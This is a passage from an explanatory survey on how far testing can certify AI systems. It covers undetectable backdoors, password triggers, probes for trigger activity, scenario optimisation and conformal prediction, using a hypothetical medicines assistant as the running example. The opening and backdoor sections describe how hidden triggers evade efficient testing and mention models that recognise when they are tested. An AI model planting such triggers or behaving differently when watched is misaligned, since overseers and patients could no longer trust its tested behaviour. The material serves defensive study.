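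A large gap between testing and deployment can therefore remain after adaptive testing only if something about the deployment questions is hidden from the tester. The simplest example is a password. Suppose the clinics' software attaches a long secret code to every question, and the assistant misbehaves only when the code is present. Every deployment question then triggers the flaw, but a tester making 10,000 guesses has practically no chance of triggering it. Srivastava proves a result of this kind with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The proof fails if the tester can compute the function in the easy direction, because the tester could then build trigger questions from scratch. A model that recognises tests similarly relies on differences between deployment and what the tester can imitate.

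### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone change a model's behaviour with a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that the customer has no practical way of detecting. In their example, a bank pays a contractor to train a program that decides on loans. The program does well on the bank's own test data, but the contractor keeps a key that lets them alter any application slightly so that the program approves it.

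"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results. The first is that if secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that a customer who can only query it, using any efficient algorithm but lacking the key, will not find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The second covers a customer who also has the weights and the training data. For two fairly simple training methods, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain lattice or graph problems are hard.

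This result goes further than the argument about the copied assistant, which applies to a tester who runs out of questions. Here the tester may ask as many questions as any efficient algorithm could and still learn nothing. The result also affects certificates of robustness, the property that small changes to an input never flip the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an undetectable backdoor in a robust training method would produce a classifier that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a perfectly robust one, even though a small change to any input can flip its answer.

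These theorems concern a trainer who sets out to deceive, so they don't imply that an honestly trained model will have a backdoor.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

It may be enough for the customer to recognize that a suspicious input is the trigger when it arrives, without finding the backdoor in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game about functions that output yes or no in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

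An attacker first chooses an input distribution and an original function. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. Knowing the trigger, the attacker chooses an altered function that gives a different answer on it but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Finally, the defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which. The defender can read the whole function. The trigger must be random because an attacker who also chose the trigger could make the two cases look identical.

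A defender with unlimited computing time can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use, but not otherwise. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

The defender wins by relearning the function. It labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns from that sample to predict the answer on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the suspect function's answer. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains none of the altered inputs, so that the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

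If the trigger set contains 1 in 100,000 inputs, each sample can hold about 20,000 inputs. With a VC dimension of 100, the defender then wins at least about 98.5 percent of the time. But the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, and for a model with billions of parameters the theorem gives no guarantee against a trigger this common.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited computing time can succeed for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For some classes, defence is much easier than learning. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a uniformly random input has less than one chance in a million of going through thirty questions or more. A change that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a long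 path in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can count the questions and reject the input if there are too many, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

The negative result concerns all programs of reasonable size, written as logic circuits. No efficient defender does noticeably better than random guessing if one-way functions exist and programmers can scramble any two programs with the same behaviour so that nobody can tell which is which.

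A different approach removes backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this by using known structure in the correct answers. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is proportional to body weight, and somebody has planted a wrong answer for patients who weigh exactly 70 kilograms. The developer can ask for the doses at 31 and 39 kilograms, add them to get the dose for 70, and repeat with other random splits. If the model is right on nearly all inputs, few of these queries will hit a planted error. The method needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the developer can test. However, it also requires the correct answers to have a known structure, and few questions that patients ask have answers this regular.

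### Are trained models arbitrary functions?

One objection is that the proofs cover mathematically possible functions but reveal little about real products. Developers train their assistants rather than build them by adding a rule for one question, and training may hardly ever produce anything like the copy with the fortyfold overdose.

Srivastava concedes part of this objection, acknowledging that the bounds describe worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave that way. Some evidence for the objection also comes from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), which proves related limits on checking programs and then measures how often they matter. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical".

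Many backdoor attacks slip mislabelled examples into the training data, and the model has to learn the trigger from them. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training procedure and recover the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also be too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's and defender's success rose together with the number of examples when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

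Training seems to rule out some of the functions in the proofs, but this falls far short of a worst-case bound. Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a developer with 10,000 clean tests does not have. Kaneko's result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training. Pérez-Acle's random programs are not trained models.

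A worst-case bound requires an assumption that limits what the model can do at one isolated input, for instance by restricting how quickly its behaviour changes between similar inputs. Assuming that training favours simple functions isn't enough. The class of functions that fail on exactly one input each has a VC dimension of 1, so by that measure it is about as simple as a class can be. Yet after 10,000 tests with no failures, the single failure could still be on any untested input and could be as severe as the system's outputs allow.

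Testing cannot support that assumption, because the copy with the extra rule passes every test. Support has to come from how the developer built the model, from the model's internals, or from a theory of what training produces. The objection is a fair reason to expect that most assistants with a clean record are better than the proofs let us conclude. But to certify one particular assistant, a developer still has to state which functions training cannot produce and defend that claim separately.

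### Testing with a view inside

Two models with identical test results can have different weights, so the argument about the copied assistant does not apply to a tester who can inspect the weights. But Franco and Gershenson prove that even with a full description of a finite agent, deciding whether it will ever run a dangerous program is PSPACE-complete. An efficient general method would therefore also efficiently solve every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Pérez-Acle gives a short program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. Someone who reads the whole program still cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

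Srivastava considers a more modest tool, a probe that reads the model's internal activity on an input and predicts whether the trigger is active. Let α₁ be the share of trigger inputs that the probe flags and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. To estimate the average loss in deployment to within ε_R, with a probability of error of at most η, Srivastava's theorem asks for

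m ≥ (18 / (γ² ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

samples from the deployment distribution and as many from the test distribution. For a probe that catches 90 percent of triggers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other inputs, γ is 0.89. An estimate to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence then takes about 1.25 million samples of each kind.

That figure may be unreliable because the proof treats the average loss on flagged inputs as if every test sample contributed to it, when only the flagged ones do. If triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test questions, 1.25 million samples contain about a dozen triggers, along with some 12,500 false alarms. A dozen is too few to measure how harmful triggers are.

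The theorem also requires samples from deployment, and a developer who has those can do without the probe. Running the assistant on about 18,400 deployment questions and judging the answers gives the same precision by Hoeffding's inequality. With the probe, nobody has to judge the answers to the deployment questions, which matters when judging is slow or expensive. Both methods estimate the average loss and do not bound the worst case.

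All of this also depends on γ being well above zero. In the game Christiano and colleagues analyse, a defender with rates α₀ and α₁ wins with probability ½ + γ/2. Their result about circuits therefore means no efficient probe can guarantee a useful γ for every possible model. A developer would have to measure the probe's sensitivity on this assistant using examples of the trigger, which the 10,000 clean tests probably don't contain.

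## The scenario approach: guarantees from sampled constraints

The zero-failure bound stops applying once a developer adjusts the assistant to the questions used to test it. Control engineers constantly face this problem because they often have only one set of sampled conditions for both choosing a machine's settings and checking them. The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in 2005 in *Uncertain convex programs*, bounds the failure probability of a design fitted to samples without requiring separate test samples.

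### A promise fitted to the tests

Suppose the highest dose in the assistant's 10,000 answers was 92 percent of the safe maximum, and the developer wants to promise customers the lowest possible ceiling on doses. The ceiling could be a single number, such as 92 percent. It could also be a formula based on the patient's age, weight, kidney function and so on, with ten adjustable numbers. The developer would then choose those numbers to make the ceiling as low as possible for some typical patient fixed in advance.

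Ideally the ceiling would hold for every question anyone could ask, but the developer can't check them all and instead picks the lowest ceiling that holds for the 10,000 sampled questions. This is a scenario program, in which one chooses d numbers to minimise an objective function, subject to one constraint for each of N sampled conditions.

The violation probability of the result is the chance that it violates the constraint set by a newly drawn condition. Here, that is the chance that a new answer exceeds the ceiling. It is a failure probability, except that the developer used the samples to choose the ceiling.

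The basic theory covers convex problems. A constraint is convex if every mixture of two choices that satisfy it also satisfies it. The dose ceiling constraint is convex because if two formulas both lie above a given answer, every mixture of them does too.

### Why so few samples matter

A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal would change the solution. The single-number ceiling has only one, the question that produced the 92 percent answer. The developer could delete the other 9,999 questions and get the same ceiling.

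In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), Campi and Garatti draw 1,650 random points on a plane and look for the strip with the smallest vertical width that contains them all. Three numbers describe the strip (its slope, height and width), and three of the points determine it. Each of these three points imposes a support constraint, which is a constraint whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d adjustable numbers never has more than d support constraints.

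To see how this leads to a guarantee, pick any d of the samples and work out the solution that those d alone would give. If its violation probability is above ε, the chance that the other N − d samples all satisfy it is below (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. There are C(N, d) ways to pick the d samples. The chance that at least one pick gives a bad solution that survives the remaining samples is therefore at most

C(N, d) (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.

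The simplified bound for compressed judges used the same reasoning, with 2ᵇ possible descriptions in place of C(N, d) possible picks.

This sum was the best general bound before 2008, and it is wasteful. For the strip, with ε at 1 percent, it comes to 48.4, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Campi and Garatti noticed that only one set of d samples can support the solution at a time. In a problem that always has exactly d support constraints, the chances for the different sets must therefore add up to exactly 1, whatever the number of samples. That requirement is strict enough to determine the whole distribution of the violation probability. The violation probability is at most ε, with a confidence level of 1 − β, provided that

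Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing from i = 0 to d − 1.

The left-hand side is the exact probability of exceeding ε for convex problems with exactly d support constraints, and an upper bound on that probability for all other convex problems. The strip now contains at least 99 percent of the distribution, with 99.999 percent confidence.

When d = 1, only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, and the condition becomes the zero-failure bound. For larger d, it is the Clopper–Pearson formula for d − 1 failures. A developer who fits ten numbers to the test questions therefore gets the same bound as one who sees nine failures when testing a finished system on the same number of questions.

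| Numbers fitted to 10,000 samples | Limit on the violation probability (95% confidence) | Violations this allows in 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 0.157% | 15,700 |
| 100 | 1.17% | 117,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.5% | 1.05 million |
| 5,000 | 50.8% | 5.1 million |

With the single-number ceiling, the developer can say that at most 0.03 percent of answers will recommend more than 92 percent of the safe maximum, but some of those answers could recommend forty times the maximum.

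### Choosing the number of samples

An engineer who can generate samples at will usually fixes ε and β first and then asks how many samples to draw. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler condition that is always sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For a violation probability of at most 1 percent, a β of one in a million and ten adjustable numbers, this gives 200 × (13.82 + 10), or 4,764 samples. (The exact formula gives about 3,260.)

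Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra samples because β appears only inside a logarithm in this formula. Lowering β to one in a trillion raises the requirement from 4,764 to 7,527 samples. Lowering ε from 1 percent to 0.1 percent instead raises it to 47,632. This is why papers in this field often pair extremely high confidence levels with fairly ordinary violation probabilities.

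In one example from the tutorial, Campi and colleagues design a device that cancels random noise in a system whose four parameters are uncertain. They draw 5,206 versions of the system and choose the device's two settings to minimize the worst variance among those versions. The variance is then at most 1.16 for all but 1 percent of the possible systems, with a β of 10⁻¹⁰. A device tuned to the most typical system performs better on that system, but the variance exceeds 1.16 on some others.

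The formula does not contain the number of uncertain parameters, so a problem with a thousand of them requires no more samples than a problem with four. It also works for any distribution. But "all but 1 percent" refers to the distribution the engineer sampled from, and Campi and colleagues note that this distribution sometimes expresses only how much importance the engineer gives to different conditions, not how often they occur.

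### Discarding awkward samples

A single unusual question can raise the ceiling for every patient. In *Variable Robustness Control* (2010), Campi and Garatti argue that guarding against every condition often leads to poor designs, and that an engineer may gain a lot by accepting a 99 percent guarantee instead of a 100 percent one. The developer can apply this by deleting a few sampled questions and lowering the ceiling.

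Deletion after seeing the results would be cheating under the zero-failure bound, but the scenario approach has a price for it. If the developer discards k samples, by any rule, the condition becomes

C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, where the sum runs from i = 0 to k + d − 1.

The sum counts the discarded samples as failures, and the factor in front of it accounts for the choice of which ones to discard. Discarding three questions raises the limit for the ten-number ceiling from 0.157 percent to about 0.3 percent. For the single-number ceiling, the factor is 1 and the limit is 0.078 percent, the same as when a finished system fails three questions in a test.

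Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023) point out in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints* that this bound is not tight in general. They analyse a way of removing samples in stages, solving the problem again at each stage.

### Counting after solving

The bounds so far depend on d, the largest number of samples that could support the solution, but the actual number may be much smaller. Newer results let the developer solve the problem first and then count the samples that were needed. This count, called the complexity of the solution, is the size of the smallest group of samples that would have produced the same solution by itself.

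Garatti and Campi (2021) show in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* that the resulting intervals for the violation probability are centred on the complexity divided by N. Complexity therefore works much like a count of failures. For a complexity of k, the upper limit is ε = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

(β/N) Σ C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, summing from m = k to N − 1.

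If the ten-number ceiling turns out to depend on only three questions, the limit is 0.107 percent instead of 0.157 percent. If it depends on all ten, the limit is 0.218 percent, which is worse than the original bound because the calculation has to allow for every possible count before the solution is known.

More importantly, this formula does not require convexity. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* had already noted in 2019 that the original proofs use convexity only to limit the number of support constraints. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to non-convex problems and to decision rules that don't minimise anything.

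Non-convex problems remain harder in practice. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* that the complexity can be as large as N, which makes the limit 100 percent. An engineer therefore can't generally work out in advance how many samples will be enough. Finding the smallest group of samples that reproduces the solution may also mean removing samples one at a time and solving a difficult problem again each time. Any group that reproduces the solution gives a valid limit, but a larger group gives a weaker one.

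Gallo and colleagues avoid most of this work for problems in which chance affects only the limits, such as deciding which power stations to switch on when demand is uncertain. If there are q limits, only the strictest sampled value of each matters, so at most q samples determine which choices are allowed. The guarantee covers every allowed choice, including one from a solver that stopped before finding the best.

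Developers may also care about a property that they did not design for. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) addresses this case. Suppose the developer has set the ceiling and then wants to know how often an answer will come within 5 percent of it. The developer counts the questions that support the ceiling, adds the number of other sampled questions with such a near miss, and uses the total as the complexity. If the total is 20, the chance of a near miss or a violation on a new question is at most about 0.36 percent. The developer needs no new questions for this, even though the same ones were used to choose the ceiling.

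### Too many numbers in a neural network

A neural network's adjustable numbers are its weights, which may number in the billions. If d is larger than N, the sum in the Campi–Garatti bound covers every possible outcome and equals 1, so the bound can't limit the violation probability to anything below 100 percent. By the simpler formula, fitting 8 billion weights with a violation probability of at most 1 percent would take 1.6 trillion samples. The theorem wouldn't apply even with that many, because the training problem isn't convex.

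Counting the complexity after solving still doesn't give a useful bound for ordinary network training. This method assumes that the solution stays the same when we add a sample it already satisfies. In ordinary training, almost every example moves the weights a little, even if the network already gets it right. Removing almost any example would therefore change the result, so the complexity would be close to N.

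In *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, Berger and Jungers (2025) study which methods of choosing a solution from samples become reliable as the number of samples grows. A method is reliable if the possible solutions have a finite VC dimension, or if a fixed number of samples is always enough to reconstruct the solution. Both conditions are well known, but neither is necessary, since Berger and Jungers construct reliable methods that violate the first and others that violate the second. A network trained by a method that meets neither condition may still generalise well, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

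Researchers who want a guarantee for a neural network therefore fit only a small part of the problem to the samples and leave the rest fixed.

### Fitting a simple surrogate

*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepPAC, an early tool for checking whether an image classifier keeps its label when every pixel may change by up to a certain amount. The tool draws random altered images and records how far the score of each wrong label falls below the score of the right one. It then fits a linear function to these differences, with a margin wide enough to include every sample.

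This is a scenario program, so the linear function is accurate to within the margin on all but a fraction ε of altered images. The highest value of a linear function over the whole permitted range is easy to compute. If every wrong label still scores below the right one when the margin is added to that value, DeepPAC passes the image.

Even the surrogate has too many coefficients to fit all at once. For images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels and ten labels, the program had 7,065 variables and more than 630,000 constraints, and it ran out of memory even with ε set to 40 percent. DeepPAC therefore handles each label separately. It makes a rough fit, then refits only the most important coefficients on further samples. Finally, it fixes all the coefficients and fits only the margin to a new set of samples, so d is 1.

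Li and colleagues compared DeepPAC with PROVERO, a tool that tests directly whether the failure probability among randomly altered images is below a limit. Both used a 1 percent limit and 99.9 percent confidence. PROVERO usually passed changes of more than 100 brightness levels out of 255, even though a standard attack found misclassified images at smaller changes. DeepPAC's answers mostly fell between the largest change that a formal verifier could prove safe and the smallest at which the attack succeeded.

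PROVERO was right about the failure probability, because an attacker who follows the network's gradients can easily find misclassified images even when they are rare among random alterations. DeepPAC's theorem also allows 1 percent of altered images to fall outside the margin, and the attacker's images could be among them. DeepPAC's estimates were more realistic because it extrapolated the linear trend to the worst corner of the range. This suited these networks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work in general.

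### Fitting one correction

A collision-avoidance system must distinguish safe starting states from unsafe ones. For three cars, each with a position and a heading, a starting state has nine coordinates, which is too many for exact calculation on a grid. The DeepReach program trains a neural network to estimate how close the cars will come to colliding if they steer as well as possible. The states from which the network predicts an unavoidable collision form a neural reachable tube, and the rest are supposedly safe.

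Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, correct for the network's mistakes by counting a state as safe only if the network's estimate exceeds a threshold. They draw random states from the supposedly safe region, simulate the cars from each one, and count the collisions. The scenario program has only one adjustable number, the threshold, however large the network is.

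An earlier method accepted only thresholds at which no simulation ended in a collision. It gave a safe region with a volume of 0.56 and a safety level of 99.999 percent. Lin and Bansal allowed some collisions and counted them as discarded samples. This enlarged the region by almost half, to 0.81, but lowered the safety level to 99.974 percent, with a β of 10⁻¹⁶. The limit on the region's unsafe share therefore rose from 0.001 to 0.026 percent. Whether the larger region justifies the higher limit depends on what happens in the unsafe part.

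Lin and Bansal can compare many thresholds on the same simulations and choose the one they prefer, because with a β of 10⁻¹⁶, the chance that any of the bounds is false is at most one in 10 billion, even for a million thresholds.

The correction can't make up for a poor network. In a rocket-landing task with no-go zones, no threshold gave a usable region at a safety level of 99.99 percent. After Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, they could certify a region with a volume of 0.19. They also prove that their bound is identical to one from conformal prediction, a method that starts from ranked scores.

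### Fitting the last layer

A certificate function can be used to prove, without simulating every path, that a noisy system is likely to reach its goal safely. The function assigns a number to each state. This number must never be negative, must be at most 1 in every possible starting state and at least some large value B in every unsafe state, and must tend to fall as the system moves. If these conditions hold everywhere, the system will reach the goal before entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/B.

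In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) use neural networks as certificate functions. They first train the network in the usual way, then freeze everything except the last layer, draw new random states, and search for last-layer weights that maximize B while satisfying the conditions at every sampled state. Because the network's output is linear in those weights, this is a convex problem with few variables. The second step was needed in every case study, because the network from the first step violated a condition at one or more of the sampled states.

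With a million samples and a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the method took 94 seconds on a ten-dimensional system. The conditions held on all but at most 0.013 percent of states, and the value of B corresponded to a 99.9994 percent chance of reaching the goal safely. Kong and colleagues also developed a method that divides the state space into cells and proves the conditions for every state in each cell. On a five-dimensional system, this method took about 32 hours to prove a 95 percent chance of success, while the sampling method took 31 seconds.

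The slow method proves more, however. The formula 1 − 1/B requires the conditions to hold at every state, so if they fail anywhere in the remaining 0.013 percent, the 99.9994 percent figure is unproven. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that sampling does not rule out such a failure, and they present the figure on the assumption that the conditions hold there too.

### Small regions that the system may visit often

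A violating region of 0.013 percent can still be wide in ten dimensions. If the states fill a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube with 0.013 percent of its volume has edges 41 percent as long. A system moving through the space could easily pass through it.

Controllers also visit some states much more often than random sampling does. A controller that balances a pendulum brings it upright from wherever it starts and keeps it there, so the pendulum spends most of its time in a tiny part of the state space. If the certificate fails in that part, almost every run will reach the failure, but a randomly sampled state would almost never reveal it.

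One remedy is to sample whole runs. Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) do this in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, where a run from a random start counts as a violation if the certificate fails at any moment. They prove that the violation probability falls roughly in proportion to k/n, where k is the effective number of parameters and n the number of runs, and their result also covers non-convex problems. Lin and Bansal's simulations likewise follow each run to its end. A violation probability for whole runs accounts for where the controller steers the system, as long as the controller stays the same.

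The guarantee still depends on how the runs begin. A collision-avoidance system may take over only when another driver, human or automatic, has put the cars in danger. Its starting states are then those the other driver tends to produce, and states from the unsafe 0.026 percent of Lin and Bansal's region could be much more common among them than among random states. An opponent can make failures even more frequent by deliberately steering the system towards them, as the KataGo adversary did.

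The developer's dose ceiling has the same weakness, since the few test questions that would lead to a dose above it could be common at the clinics that use the obsolete unit. Ruling out a violating region altogether requires an assumption about how the system behaves between the samples. In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) class guarantees based on such assumptions separately from scenario bounds.

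## Conformal prediction: guarantees from ranked scores

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to a model's output and guarantees how often the margin will be wide enough. It works with any model, however inaccurate, because the proof depends only on how the errors rank. For the medicines assistant, it produces the same dose ceiling as the scenario approach, but its proof is much shorter and makes it easier to see which patients the guarantee can leave out.

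### From scores to a threshold

Suppose the assistant estimates the right dose for each patient, and the developer wants to replace the estimate with a range that usually contains the right dose. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, uses one set of data to train the model and a separate calibration set to measure its errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the procedure, which has four steps:

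1. Choose a score that is high when the model is badly wrong. Here it is the distance between the assistant's estimate and the dose that a pharmacist considers right.
2. Compute the score for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. For a new question, accept every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

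With 999 calibration examples and an error rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 12 milligrams, the assistant reports its estimate plus or minus 12 milligrams. The probability that this range contains the right dose, called the coverage, is then at least 95 percent. A worse model has the same coverage but wider ranges.

Another version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration. But it requires retraining the model for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a large language model.

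The procedure also works when there is no right answer to predict. In the safety test, the score is the recommended dose divided by the safe maximum, and coverage is the probability that a new score stays under the threshold.

### The rank argument

If the examples are exchangeable, every ordering of the n calibration scores and the new score is equally probable, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when the scores are sorted.

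Let k be ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The new score is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it lands in one of the first k positions. The probability of that is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. (This assumes that no two scores are equal, but ties can only raise the coverage.)

Exchangeability is needed only for the claim that the new score is equally likely to land at any position in the ranking. The claim fails if the developer calibrates on training examples, because a model usually makes smaller errors on them, so the new score would tend to land near the top. It also fails if an attacker chooses the deployment questions or if they come from a different distribution than the calibration questions.

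### The largest of 10,000 scores

The developer of the assistant has 10,000 scores and wants the smallest possible error rate. The lowest rate that gives a usable threshold is 1/10,001, which sets the threshold at the largest score. Any lower rate would require the 10,001st smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite by convention.

The largest score in the 10,000 tests was 92 percent of the safe maximum, so the chance that the next answer scores higher is at most 1 in 10,001, or about 1,000 answers in 10 million. The zero-failure bound for the same tests was higher, at 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 answers in 10 million.

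The two figures differ because the conformal one is an average over calibration sets. If a thousand developers each tested the same assistant on 10,000 fresh questions and set the ceiling at the highest dose they saw, some would draw no awkward questions and set it too low. Averaged over the developers, the chance of exceeding the ceiling is at most 1 in 10,001, but for an individual developer it may be several times higher. The zero-failure bound holds individually for about 950 of the thousand.

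If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution and r of the m calibration scores lie above the threshold, the chance that a new score exceeds the threshold varies between developers according to a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and m − r. With r = 0 and m = 10,000, this chance is above ε for a fraction (1 − ε)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of developers, which matches the zero-failure formula.

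| Share of developers | Their chance of exceeding the ceiling is at most | Answers above the ceiling in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.007% | 690 |
| 63% | 0.010% | 1,000 |
| 95% | 0.030% | 3,000 |
| 99% | 0.046% | 4,600 |

The 95 percent line is more useful than the average to a developer with one product and one calibration set, though a regulator who approves thousands of products might reasonably care about the average.

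Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to get that kind of confidence by running conformal prediction at a slightly stricter level. For an average coverage of 99 percent, the developer leaves 99 of the 10,000 scores above the threshold. To have 95 percent confidence that this particular threshold covers at least 99 percent of new questions, the developer can leave only 83 above it. The adjustment requires independent draws, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeability.

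The rank argument also gives the chance that every answer in the deployment stays under the ceiling. This happens only if the largest of all 10,010,000 scores is among the 10,000 in the calibration set, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian formula gave the same figure for a deployment without failures, but it required a particular prior. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take 190 million calibration questions.

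### The same theorem as the scenario approach

Control engineers developed the scenario approach and statisticians developed conformal prediction, largely separately. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives the standard guarantees of each from the other.

The conformal threshold is the smallest number that is at least as large as every score left after discarding the r highest. Finding it is a scenario program with one adjustable number. This program always has exactly one support constraint, so the scenario formula is exact and gives the beta distribution above.

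Conversely, the rank argument gives a short proof of a scenario bound. Suppose a convex problem always has exactly d support constraints, and we solve it for m samples, then add a new sample and solve it again. If the new sample violates the old solution, it must be one of the d support constraints of the enlarged problem. All m + 1 samples are equally likely to be among those d, so the average violation probability is d/(m + 1). For the dose ceiling with ten adjustable numbers, this average is at most 10 in 10,001, or 0.1 percent, compared with the scenario approach's 95 percent limit of 0.157 percent.

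Another paper called *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) extends this proof to designs that discard awkward samples. A new sample can violate the solution only if, once it is added to the problem, the method would either discard it or need it to determine the solution. With r discarded samples and at most ζ that determine the solution, the average violation probability is at most (r + ζ)/(m + 1). Discarding three questions for the ten-number ceiling gives a bound of 13 in 10,001. The proof bounds only the average violation probability. It doesn't need convexity, but it requires that the solution stay the same when any sample that is neither discarded nor needed to determine it is removed. Some ways of discarding samples don't meet this condition.

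Calafiore also combines several thresholds into one certificate by adding up their error rates, which is useful for multi-step forecasts. In a simulation, a controller forecast a system's output four steps ahead, with margins calibrated on 120 examples. One set of margins was looser at the early steps and another at the late steps. The same certificate held for both, giving 92.6 percent confidence that at most 22 percent of trajectories would leave the margins. But when the controller used the margins to stay below an output limit, it broke the limit 1.7 percent of the time with one set and 0.25 percent with the other, a difference in safety that the certificate didn't predict.

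Conformal methods that adapt the shape of their prediction sets usually need one data set to choose the shape and another to calibrate the sets. Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, do both with a single data set and take the coverage guarantee from scenario theory, but the bound weakens with each additional fitted number, as it did for the dose ceiling.

The proofs for both methods also address only how often a new sample exceeds the threshold, not by how much, so hypothetical assistants A and B would almost always receive the same ceiling and the same guarantee.

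### Patients the average leaves out

Coverage is also an average over questions. Suppose 1 percent of questions concern patients on dialysis, and the assistant's range contains the right dose for everyone except them. Coverage is then 99 percent, as guaranteed, but in 10 million queries the assistant would give 100,000 wrong ranges, all for dialysis patients.

Marginal coverage is a guarantee that holds on average over all questions, while conditional coverage holds for each kind of question. The method tends to concentrate failures in the kinds of question the model handles worst, because an error rate of 1 percent puts the threshold just below the top 1 percent of scores. If the model is much worse at one kind of question than at any other, most of those top scores will come from that kind.

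If the developers know which group to worry about, they can calibrate it separately. About 100 of the 10,000 calibration examples are dialysis questions. The rank argument applies within this group, so using the group's largest score as the threshold gives an average error rate of about 1 in 101. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for any fixed division into groups, but a group with fewer than about 1/α examples gets an infinite threshold.

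The groups can also depend on the right answer. This lets the developer limit the share of overdoses that a judge misses, which the certificates from Lamb and colleagues could not do. Suppose the developer has 99 known overdoses that the judge was not trained on. If the judge flags every answer it rates at least as suspicious as the least suspicious of the 99, it will miss at most 1 overdose in 100 on average. This guarantee assumes that the known overdoses are exchangeable with future ones, and the rule may cause many false alarms.

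Often the developer doesn't know which group to worry about. A cruder method protects every sufficiently large group at once. If the overall error rate is α, a group that makes up a share δ of the questions has an error rate of at most α/δ, which it reaches only if every error falls in that group. Setting the ceiling at the largest of 10,000 scores gives an average error rate of 1 in 10,001, so any group that makes up at least 1 percent of the questions has an average error rate below 1 percent. Questions with an obsolete unit make up only 1 in 100,000, so their bound is about 10, which is no limit because an error rate can't exceed 1.

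This makes the ranges wider for everyone to protect groups that may not need it. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method that works for every distribution can do much better when inputs vary continuously and the groups can be arbitrary.

### No guarantee for each question

Ideally, the developer would have a guarantee for each individual question. If no question is ever repeated exactly, any method that provides this guarantee for every possible distribution is useless. For a numerical answer such as a dose, it must return an infinitely long range with probability at least 1 − α. A method that ignores the data and returns every possible answer with probability 1 − α, and none otherwise, does just as well.

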